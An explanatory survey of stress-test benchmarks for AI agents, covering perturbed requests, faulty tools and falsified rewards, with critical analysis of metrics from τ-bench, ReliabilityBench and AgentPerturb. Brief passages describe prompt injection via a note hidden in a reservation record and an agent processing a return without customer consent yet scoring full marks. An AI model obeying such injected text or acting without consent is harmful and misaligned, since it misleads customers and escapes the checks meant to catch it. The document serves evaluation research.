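# Stress-test benchmarks for AI agents: controlled perturbation of inputs, tools and rewards, and the case for shared recipes

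## What a stress test adds to an agent benchmark

An AI agent is a language model or other trained program that pursues a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically as success or failure. Most benchmarks give the agent a clear request, working tools and correct feedback. A stress-test benchmark keeps the tasks but deliberately spoils one of those conditions, for example by cutting a detail from the request or making a tool fail, and measures how far the success rate falls. Fault injection means making a component fail or return wrong data to see how the rest of the system responds. Testing under bad conditions is much older than language models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation rules that require sensor tests in extreme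 temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

Researchers stress-test agents because real users are vague and real software breaks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, criticize existing benchmarks for pairing carefully edited instructions with stable tools, when outside services often return partial results or none. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, searched public bug reports for concrete cases. In one, the client for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, sets no time limit by default, so it can hang forever on a slow tool. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software running the agent froze.

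### One reservation, followed through the loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a standard customer-service benchmark for agents, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the airline tasks, the agent gets a written policy and tools for searching flights and for reading or changing a database of 2,000 reservations. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want.

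One reservation in that database is a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, out on 22 May 2024 and back on 26 May. Suppose the customer asks to fly home a day later. The agent first needs the customer's ID and the reservation number. It then calls the tool `get_reservation_details` and reads the record, because the policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets and allows them on other tickets only if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. The software does not enforce these rules, so the agent has to. It then searches for flights on 27 May, describes the best one with its price, and asks which card to use. It must wait for an explicit "yes" before calling `update_reservation_flights`, reading the result and telling the customer the change has gone through.

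This cycle of reading, acting and reading the result is called the agent loop. The harness is the software that runs the loop and supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, then gives a score of one or zero. The agent never sees this score. In other settings, especially when an agent is still learning, it receives a reward during the loop that shapes what it does next.

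A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to one part of this loop. The mildest kind touches only the customer's words. "Please move my return to the 27th" becomes "something has come up, can I fly back a day later?", and a competent agent should do exactly the same thing. A harsher version leaves out the new date altogether. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, build cases of this sort so that the agent can still succeed by asking, at which point the simulated user supplies the missing fact. (τ-bench customers already hold things back. The instruction for one of them tells the simulator to volunteer nothing, so a tester has to know what the customer would normally say before anything can count as missing.)

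A stress test can also leave the request unchanged and break a tool. For example, the agent asks for the reservation and gets back "Tool execution timed out". This is an explicit fault, meaning the agent receives a clear sign of failure, such as a timeout or an error code. Zhou and colleagues inject it by having the harness intercept the agent's first tool call and return the error message instead of the real result. An agent gets full credit if it tries the right tool again and no credit if it gives up.

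The next fault is harder to detect. The agent calls `update_reservation_flights` and the tool returns "status: success", but the database does not change. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to interpret fault-injection tests, uses this case. It is a silent fault, meaning that the result looks exactly like a normal one. The agent can catch it by reading the reservation again before replying, which will show the old flight still there. If the agent trusts the success message instead, the customer will go to the airport on the wrong day, because nothing in the conversation would have alerted either of them to the error.

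The last kind of perturbation corrupts the signals an agent uses to judge which actions are worth taking. Zhou and colleagues give the correct tool a misleading description and add a wrong tool whose name ends in "_Fast" or "_Budget". In the airline task, the wrong tool would be called `update_reservation_flights_Fast`. In other cases, they attach response times to the tools. They classify these labels under "reward" because a deployed agent may well be rewarded for speed or low cost as well as for correctness. If the agent learns from rewards, a tester can falsify the reward itself, so that a failed flight change counts as a success.

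### Same task, same model, one difference

A failure under one of these faults is weak evidence on its own, because the agent might have got that reservation wrong anyway. Testers therefore run the task twice, once clean and once with the perturbation, and keep everything else the same. Xu and colleagues use the same harness and the benchmark's own grader for both runs, and each perturbation changes only one source of information. They can then attribute a difference between the runs to that change.

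The harness has to stay fixed because it can hide a fault from the model. If it automatically repeats failed calls, a timeout may never reach the model, and the test then measures the harness's retry rule rather than the model's response to the fault. The user simulator is harder to keep fixed. When the tester deletes the travel date from the request, the simulated customer must be able to supply it when asked, so the customer's behaviour changes along with the message.

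He and colleagues inject a fault into a task only after the same agent configuration has solved the clean version. This excludes tasks the agent fails even without a fault, but it also means that different agents face different sets of faulted tasks. Rabanser and colleagues instead run every task with and without faults and compare the two success rates.

Two agents can have the same clean score on τ-bench's airline tasks even if only one of them retries after a timeout and rereads a reservation after changing it. The benchmark's database tools are short deterministic programs, and a valid change always takes effect, so these habits don't improve the score. The tools do return errors, such as "payment not found", but these accurately report the agent's own mistakes. A buyer who ranks agents by score and price will choose the agent without these habits, because the other spends money on checks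 that never find a problem.

Even a high clean score therefore provides no direct evidence about these habits. The score can also miss misconduct on a clean task. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could process a return without the customer's consent and still earn full marks, since the final database would be correct. The agents that do best on clean tasks may also cope best with broken tools, which would make the clean score a serviceable stand-in, but finding out requires running the perturbed half.

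### Reruns, accidents and attacks

An agent that succeeds one day can fail the next for three different reasons, and people tend to call all of them a lack of robustness.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when nobody has changed the task, because language models choose their words partly at random, and so does the simulated customer. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on a task has only about a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. Turning off the random choice does not remove all of the variation. Rabanser and colleagues turn it off wherever the model allows it and still run each task five times, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers can change an answer. They treat consistency across identical runs and robustness to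 changed conditions as separate properties.

In a stress test, run-to-run variation can be mistaken for the effect of the fault. With 50 airline tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so if three tasks happen to flip from success to failure, the tester sees a six-point drop that the fault did not cause. To tell the two apart, testers have to repeat the clean runs as well as the perturbed ones, which is expensive.

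Incidental noise, by contrast, involves a real change that nobody intends as harm. For example, the customer is vague, the connection drops, or a record comes back with half its fields missing.

Attacks differ from ordinary faults because an adversary causes them deliberately. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in data that the agent will read. A note inside a reservation record might tell the agent to send a travel certificate to a stranger. Xu and colleagues treat AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that places such instructions in the data tools return, as a test of adversarial robustness, which their own perturbations do not cover. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude attacks and study only "natural variation and incidental faults". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, lists attack benchmarks separately from its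 measure of recovery from ordinary errors, such as a missing web page.

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks are worth keeping separate because they call for different behaviour and different statistics. An agent should try again after a timeout, but it should ignore an injected instruction and carry on with the customer's task. An agent could be good at one and bad at the other. The natural frequency of a fault also matters less when someone can cause it on purpose. If a malformed record turns up once in a million calls, an airline can probably live with an agent that mishandles it, but an attacker who finds the weakness will send that record every time.

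Some noise is hard to classify as incidental or adversarial. Wang and colleagues start from problems they found in logs of conversations between users and agents, such as ambiguous or contradictory requests, truncated results and wrong facts in a tool's output. They have a language model write the noise, and they tune its instructions until the noise does as much damage as possible to one strong reference agent while leaving at least one path to the correct outcome. They then freeze the instructions and use them on every agent in the study. They call the procedure adversarial, which is accurate for the search method, but the noise itself belongs with incidental noise because it imitates ordinary mishaps and most of it serves no one's purpose. The users on their list who deliberately probe the limits of what the agent knows are close to the border. A score from such a test describes how the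 agent performs under bad conditions and shouldn't be read as a forecast of its average performance.

The stress tests that matter from here on are those that use incidental noise, including noise that the tester picked because it was hard.

### Two questions

Breaking a tool to lower an agent's score is easier than learning something from the drop. The perturbed task must still be solvable, since any agent would fail an impossible one. The fault should also resemble one that happens in real use. With silent faults, it also matters what the agent had seen when it made its mistake. An agent that tells a customer the flight has changed after reading the unchanged reservation has failed differently from one that never looked at the reservation.

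The second question is whether research groups should all use the same perturbations, which they currently do not. Xu and colleagues remove, pad or falsify information in four kinds of input that an agent receives. Zhou and colleagues sort 22 types of perturbation by where each enters the agent's loop, and Wang and colleagues divide theirs into noise from users and noise from tools. Each group reports how well agents hold up, but under different perturbations.

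Even before perturbation, the tasks can differ between stress tests. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Wang and colleagues build on τ-bench's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), which adds a telecom domain where the customer can also use tools. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that tests on τ²-Bench, mentions that the benchmark's latest release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. Two groups can therefore both say that they tested agents on airline reservations even though their tasks were noticeably different. He and colleagues guard against this by naming the exact version of the τ-bench code they ran.

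A perturbation recipe fully specifies a fault, including what to change, how, how strongly, when and for how long, and the random seed (the number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable), so that another group can run the identical test. It is still disputed whether shared recipes would make scores comparable or would mainly give developers a fixed list of faults to train against.

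## How a controlled perturbation is defined and scored

Researchers use a standard model of decision-making, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to describe what a stress test changes. In this model, the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state and picks an action from the set available to it. A transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the action, and a reward function scores the step. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

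Zhou and colleagues apply this model to agents that use tools. The hidden state includes what the customer really wants, the code behind each tool and whether each service is working. The observation is everything the agent can read, such as the conversation, the list of tools and the results of earlier calls. An action is a tool's name plus its arguments. In the airline example, the reservation database is part of the hidden state, and the agent learns about it only by calling tools such as `get_reservation_details`.

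Noise can enter at four points. A typo in the customer's message or a missing field in a record corrupts the observation. An extra tool with a nearly identical name changes the set of actions. A tool that times out instead of changing the flight alters the transition. Finally, a tester can falsify the reward, or the information about cost and speed that an agent uses to judge its options. (Zhou and colleagues put that information in the tool descriptions, so strictly speaking their reward perturbations change the observation too.)

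The same error message can result from perturbing different points in a tool call. Suppose a call to book a flight returns a timeout. If the tester blocked the call, no booking was made and the agent should try again. If the booking went through and only the reply was lost, trying again could buy a second ticket. The agent sees the same message in both cases, so a careful agent checks the customer's reservations before retrying. If the tester records only "timeout", readers of the results can't tell whether a retry was safe.

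### Rules for a fair test

Changing one thing at a time makes a drop in score easy to attribute, but real faults can arrive together. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore combines limited visibility, noisy readings, shifting rules and drift in the agent's own state, and also varies single stressors alone. Even a change to one target can involve several edits. At the "medium" setting that Rabanser and colleagues use, a flight record comes back with renamed fields, "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00" and an extra layer of wrapping. If an agent does worse, the score alone isn't enough to tell which edit was responsible.

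Keeping a perturbed task solvable can take extra work. When Rabanser and colleagues rename the parameter `reservation_id` to `reservationId`, their software translates the new name back before the tool runs, so a correct call still works. Xu and colleagues run their perturbed tasks through a validation pipeline meant to keep each task's goal unchanged and achievable. The answer key may also need to change. If a fault permanently blocks a flight change, the best an agent can do is tell the customer, but a checker that requires the new flight to be in the database will score that as a failure.

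Testers have to set the severity of a fault by what reaches the model. Rabanser and colleagues set a fault rate of 20% per tool call, but in their published pseudocode each fault triggers up to three automatic recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the model on about 2.1% of calls. Most models scored near the ceiling on fault robustness, and the study concluded that they handle technical failures gracefully, but if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the models rarely encountered a failure.

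The timing of a fault also matters, because a timeout while reading a record is easier to recover from than one halfway through a series of changes. Zhou and colleagues always inject each tool fault at the agent's first call, so that all models face it at the same step. Their test therefore contains no faults late in a task.

Every agent should face the same perturbation, but a shared fault rate does not guarantee this. Even with the same random seed, a fault on the third call might hit a flight search for one agent and a booking for another. Tying the fault to a named event, such as the first attempt to change a reservation, makes the perturbation more similar across agents. Text perturbations are easier to hold constant because they can be generated once and stored for reuse, as Rabanser and colleagues do with their paraphrases.

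Lastly, a checker should score what the agent did, regardless of how it phrased its reply. Otherwise it may penalize an unusual but correct reply or reward a confident claim that the flight has changed when it hasn't. τ-bench's database check does this, but its check of the agent's messages looks for exact text. In one shop task from Yao and colleagues, the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64", the savings the customer asked about. If a perturbation led the agent to write "54,04", the check would fail a correct answer.

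### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools in a single function, R(*k*, ε, λ), which is the share of tasks an agent solves in all *k* runs when the tester alters the request at strength ε and makes tools fail at intensity λ. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary clean score. Gupta calls the function a reliability surface and proposes summarizing it by its volume, its slope in each direction and the point where it falls below an acceptable level.

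Gupta borrows from metamorphic testing to grade reworded requests. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software whose correct output is hard to specify. The tester states how the output should change, if at all, when the input changes. For example, if every road is two-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A. The tester can check this without knowing the distance.

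Gupta's version for agents, the action metamorphic relation, compares final states instead of outputs. It combines a rule for rewriting the request with a rule for how the final state should change, which is usually that it shouldn't. One task asks the agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January for Bob, and the database holds one flight at $500 and one at $300. Bob should end up with a confirmed seat on the $300 flight however the tester rewords the request, though the agent may search in a different order or write a different reply.

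The rewrites include synonyms, paraphrases, reordered constraints, irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and different ways of writing dates. Some of these can change the task. Replacing a date with "tomorrow" preserves the task only if the agent knows today's date, and a model-written paraphrase could drop the word "cheapest".

For broken tools, Gupta defines fault profiles, which specify how often calls fail and in what way. The profile for λ = 0.2 makes 17.5% of calls fail. Half of these faults are timeouts or temporary rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. The rest are truncated responses, changed data formats and out-of-date data.

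Before each tool call, the injection algorithm draws a random number and uses the profile to determine whether a fault occurs and which one. If there is no fault, the tool runs normally. If a retry could fix the fault, the agent gets an error message and the tool does not run. For any other fault, the tool runs and the algorithm alters its response. Each call gets a fresh draw, so even faults meant to be permanent don't persist. Gupta's "hard" rate limit represents a suspended account, but as the algorithm is written, the next call would probably succeed.

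The main experiment used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each agent attempted every task twice under each combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults, which gave 480 episodes (complete attempts at a task) per model. Gupta used another 320 episodes to compare individual types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

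Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, or from 155 to 141 successes out of 160. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The Gemini result is less solid than 14 lost episodes may suggest, because each of the 20 tasks contributed eight episodes to each figure. Two tasks that the agents could no longer solve after the rewording would be enough to produce a fall of that size.

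Gupta labels the 96.9% in one place as the result with no faults, but only 80 Gemini episodes used both original requests and working tools, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88%. The figure matches 155 out of 160, which means half of the episodes behind it had tool faults.

The comparisons between faults rest on even smaller differences. With 80 episodes per condition, agents succeeded 79 times with timeouts alone, 77 times with mixed faults and 75 times with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the difference between rate limits and timeouts is only four episodes. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which Gupta attributes to ReAct's simpler retry logic. The gap is suggestive, but chance could plausibly produce it in samples this small.

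Gupta acknowledges several of these limits, including that two runs per configuration cannot show how consistency declines over more repetitions and that rare failures may take more than 10,000 episodes to detect. Both models are also old, dating from 2024. Gupta nevertheless advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The experiment included no production data, and Gemini scored 84% even under the harshest combination of rewording and faults.

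### What ε and λ measure

Gupta gives each type of rewrite a weight and defines ε as the sum of the weights of the types the tester applied. The paper never states the weights, and it describes the levels inconsistently. Paraphrasing first appears at ε = 0.3 in the definitions but at ε = 0.2 in the experiments.

Even with better documentation, ε would not measure how much a request has changed, because the formula depends only on which types of edit the tester used. Replacing one word with a synonym counts the same as replacing ten. The formula also doesn't measure how much harder the new request is to understand, so there's no reason to think a request at 0.2 is twice as altered as one at 0.1.

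This undermines the slope and the volume. If Gupta had labelled the same medium edits 0.4, the slope along ε would have halved without any change in the agents' behaviour. The levels still work as names for fixed sets of edits, which another group could reuse to compare success rates. But they can't support claims about how quickly performance declines as requests become more different.

λ has a more concrete meaning because it tracks how often tools fail. But the mix of faults changes along with the frequency. The light profile contains timeouts, slow responses and empty results, while the heavy one adds suspended accounts and cascading failures. If an agent did worse under the heavy profile, the cause could be more faults or nastier ones.

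The lack of a measured distance also affects more formal definitions of robustness. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a uniform guarantee, which it describes as too restrictive in practice, from a probabilistic one. Under the probabilistic guarantee, perturbations up to a given magnitude have only a small probability of reducing performance by more than a set amount. This guarantee is clear only if the tester can say how large a perturbation is.

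### Drop and retention

The simplest robustness score is the drop, which is the clean score minus the perturbed score in percentage points. Retention is the perturbed score divided by the clean score. The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 90% | 50% | A |
| Perturbed score | 75% | 39% | A |
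| Drop | 15 points | 11 points | B |
| Retention | 0.83 | 0.78 | A |
| Growth in failures | 10% to 25% (2.5 times) | 50% to 61% (1.2 times) | B |

The drop tends to make weak agents look more robust than they are, because an agent that solves only 10% of clean tasks can't lose more than ten points. Retention corrects for this by dividing the perturbed score by the clean score, but it becomes unstable when the clean score is low. On 50 tasks, one extra failure lowers retention by 0.2 for an agent that solved five clean tasks and by about 0.02 for one that solved 45. The growth in failures is closer to what a company would notice after deployment, since Agent A would generate two and a half times as many complaints.

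The same reversal appears in real results. Across all of Zhou and colleagues' perturbations, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 50.2%, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 51.8% to 34.1%. Llama had the smaller drop (17.7 points against 20.7), but o4-mini had the higher retention (0.71 against 0.66). The difference between the drops is well within the margin of error, so neither ranking is reliable. Publishing both the clean and perturbed scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

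Rabanser and colleagues cap retention at 1, so an agent that does better under perturbation gets the same score as one that doesn't change. The cap would hide a result like that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that the model MUA-RL-32B improved by one point when they added confusing extra tools. They suggest that the extra tools help some large models identify the right one, although a change that small could easily be chance. A larger improvement might mean that the original task was badly worded, and a capped score would hide that too.

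Capping also makes harmless perturbations look harmful on average. Suppose a fault has no effect, but random variation produces a retention of 0.94 in one evaluation and 1.06 in another. Without a cap, the average is correctly 1.00. With a cap, the second figure becomes 1.00 and the average falls to 0.97, so the agent wrongly appears slightly fragile.

### Worst cases and repeated runs

An average success rate can hide the fact that an agent fails on one version of every task. *AI Agent Systems* (Bin Xu, 2026), a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, gives formulas for both average and worst-case success. Average success is the share of successes across all versions of all tasks. Worst-case success counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on every version. An agent that fails on one of five paraphrases of each task scores 80% on average and zero in the worst case.

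The worst-case score falls as testers add more versions of a task, even if the perturbations have no effect, because each version gives the agent another chance to fail. An agent with a 90% chance of solving any version, run once on each of five versions, will solve all five only 59% of the time. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same number of versions.

Repeated clean runs show how much of a low worst-case score is due to chance, and pass^k summarizes them. To estimate it, Yao and colleagues run each task *n* times, count the successes, calculate what fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes, and average that fraction across tasks. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The similarly named pass@2 is the fraction of pairs with at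 least one success, which is 1 here because every pair has one.

This estimate assumes that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, for this to hold, earlier attempts must not affect the state that later attempts start from. If the tester forgets to restore the database, the second run may begin with the customer's flight already changed.

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The higher figure means the model solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. Newer models are still inconsistent from run to run. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved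 26 of the 48 tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but only 15 all three times.

Neither result measures the effect of perturbation, because nobody changed the tasks between runs. The term "robustness" can be misleading here. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses it for pass^3 divided by the ordinary success rate. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time and always fails the rest would get a perfect score on that measure, even if a single timeout would make it fail all of them. To measure consistency under stress, a tester has to calculate pass^k separately for clean and perturbed tasks, as Gupta's function allows.

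### Longer tasks meet more faults

Many fault tests set a failure rate per tool call, which makes the test harder for agents that make more calls. If each call fails independently at a nominal rate of 10%, the chance of at least one fault is 19% for a task with two calls, 65% for one with ten calls (1 − 0.9^10), and 96% for one with 30 calls.

This affects comparisons within ReliabilityBench. With working tools, the ReAct agent averaged 2.1 calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At the medium profile's failure rate of 17.5%, about a third of scheduling tasks and two-thirds of travel tasks would hit at least one fault. A larger performance drop on travel tasks would therefore not show that agents handle each fault worse there.

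A careful agent can face the same disadvantage on an identical task. Suppose one agent changes a reservation in six calls and another uses ten because it rereads each record after editing it. At a 10% fault rate per call, the first agent meets at least one fault in 47% of tasks and the second in 65%. The extra checks may well catch silent faults, but they also expose the agent to more timeouts, and the final score mixes the two effects.

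Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose easiest questions take one or two steps and whose hardest take six or more. But if errors reached the model on only about 2.1% of calls, as their pseudocode implies, even a six-call task would include an error just 12% of the time, so the test would have had little chance of detecting an effect of exposure to errors.

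Longer tasks are harder even without faults. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) groups tasks by duration to measure how pass^k declines as they get longer. τ-bench could not show this because its tasks take only minutes. A tester who wants to know whether faults do more damage in long tasks therefore needs fault-free runs at each length as a baseline.

Testers can equalize exposure by giving each task a fixed number of faults, as Zhou and colleagues do by injecting a single fault at the first call. But the test then no longer reflects that longer tasks run into more faults, which matters for estimating failures in deployment. Testers can instead keep the per-call rate and also report a recovery rate, which Bin Xu defines as, among tasks with at least one tool failure, the share that the agent still completes. Recovery rates are biased too, because longer tasks are more likely to have a fault and are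 harder to begin with. The formula doesn't distinguish injected timeouts from errors the agent caused by sending bad arguments, so testers have to log the two separately.

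## Experiments that alter the text an agent reads before it acts

An agent can fail even when all its tools work, because its instructions are vague, cluttered or false. Testers study this by changing the agent's starting text and leaving its tools alone. The method comes from prompt-robustness tests of 2023 and 2024, in which researchers altered the spelling, wording or layout of a question and checked whether a language model still answered it correctly. Agents have more text to misread, including procedures and tool descriptions, and one misreading can affect dozens of later actions.

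### AgentPerturb

In AgentPerturb, the broadest of these experiments, Xu and colleagues remove, pad or falsify information in the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool contract, which lists the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats. The four kinds of text and three types of damage give 12 combinations. In a coding task, they might delete an error trace from the earlier conversation, leave an obsolete review process beside the current one, or list a tool as `search-code` when the server only accepts `search_code`.

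Language models do most of the construction. One model reads the clean task and picks a suitable kind of text and type of damage. A model then rewrites the text, following worked examples and a list of permitted tricks. It is instructed to preserve the correct answer and leave no sign of tampering. A separate model checks the result, and Xu and colleagues discard and regenerate any candidate that fails.

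The "incorrect" edits are milder than the name suggests. The paper defines them as replacing valid information with false information, but the rewriting model is instructed to add typos, naming slips and configuration errors that the agent can recognize as mistakes. One of the two source benchmarks has no earlier conversations, so for the context edits the rewriting model invents one and then damages it. Each task has a single clean run, which serves as the baseline for all 12 perturbations. Unless that run includes the undamaged version of the invented conversation, the measured drop in performance also includes the effect of adding a conversation.

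Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, using the same harness throughout and one run per task and perturbation. *APEX-Agents* (2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with tasks that take an experienced professional an hour or two. It contains 480 tasks, although Xu and colleagues describe their 25 as the full set. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) spans 32 applications and 604 tools. Xu and colleagues kept the 25 of its tasks for which every run finished within their computing budget. If a perturbation sent agents into long loops on a task, that task was more likely to be excluded, which would make the losses look smaller.

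| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
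| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. The average drop in points was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3 against 6.6), but the relative drop was larger on Toolathlon. APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't, so their raw scores aren't comparable. Clean scores predicted these drops poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score fell by almost three times as much. More capable models tended to lose less, though with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

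The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 based on the published scores (1 would mean identical rankings). Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they plan to use an agent. This is sensible, but noise may explain part of the mismatch. For example, GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, and solving one fewer would have reduced its relative loss from 56% to 41%.

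DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop could be luck, because each task had only one clean run. The model solved seven clean Toolathlon tasks, and the published figures imply that it then succeeded in 64 of 84 perturbed runs on them, or 76%. An agent with a constant 76% chance on each task would solve all seven in one clean run of each about 15% of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the drop in all ten models' scores on both benchmarks.

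Among the five models with scores for every combination, the most damaging perturbations also differed between benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedure did the most harm, and redundant text was the worst type of damage. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far worse than anything else. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that where the damage occurs matters more than its type, because perturbations of the same kind of text tended to hurt the same tasks. The evidence for this is thin, since the average correlation between pairs of perturbations was 0.45 when both altered the same kind of text, 0.37 when they shared a type of damage and 0.39 when they shared neither.

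### Hidden costs and unnoticed errors

Success rates don't show how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover from bad input. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Xu and colleagues counted them for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Under perturbation, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. A company running such an agent would pay the usual amount for most tasks and far more for a few.

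Small edits to Hunyuan's tool contract seemed to do more harm than large ones. A false tool description, such as a claim that a file reader only handles certain file types, lowered Hunyuan's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points. One plausible reason is that a missing tool is obvious, whereas an agent can call a misdescribed tool without getting an error. But each figure comes from only 19 runs, so the drops are net losses of four tasks and one task.

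Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. It briefly expressed doubt in two runs and clearly identified a problem in one, where it gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its input. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final answer.

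In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The correct answer was therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier conversation but left it in two places in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

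This audit covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often the agent notices bad input, because a run in which it noticed and recovered would count as a success. It also explains little of the model's 41-point drop on APEX-Agents. Over 300 runs, that drop equals 123 full successes, but only ten of the audited failures came from that benchmark. Most of the loss was presumably in partial credit.

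### Changes that should make no difference

The 12 combinations call for different behaviour. If a customer pads a request with small talk, the agent should do what it would have done without it, but if the customer leaves out the travel date, the agent should find the date or ask for it. Several narrower experiments test only whether agents can ignore changes that don't affect the correct answer.

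Some of these changes may affect agents more than others. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared changes in wording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes in presentation (reordered sentences, different formatting or an irrelevant extra sentence). They call the wording changes "meaning-bearing" because they replace the words that carry the meaning, though neither kind of change should alter the correct answer. They tested ten models on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that draw on several documents. With two agent designs and some repeats, this gave 68 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

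For each combination, Zhang and Guo measured how often the agent's answer differed from its answer to the original question, whether or not that answer was right. After they matched the edits by size, rewording changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations.

The size of that gap is doubtful. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases and a somewhat larger Qwen model checked that they kept the same answer, while fixed rules produced the presentation changes. If the checker missed a paraphrase that changed the meaning, the agent's changed answer would count as a lack of robustness even if it was correct. The gap averaged 11.1 points for non-Qwen models, which implies about 40 points for Qwen models. Yet when Zhang and Guo tested another Qwen model on 200 questions per combination, the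 gap was only 1.1 points in the four combinations where they expected a clear effect. When they had a different model regrade a sample of answers, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

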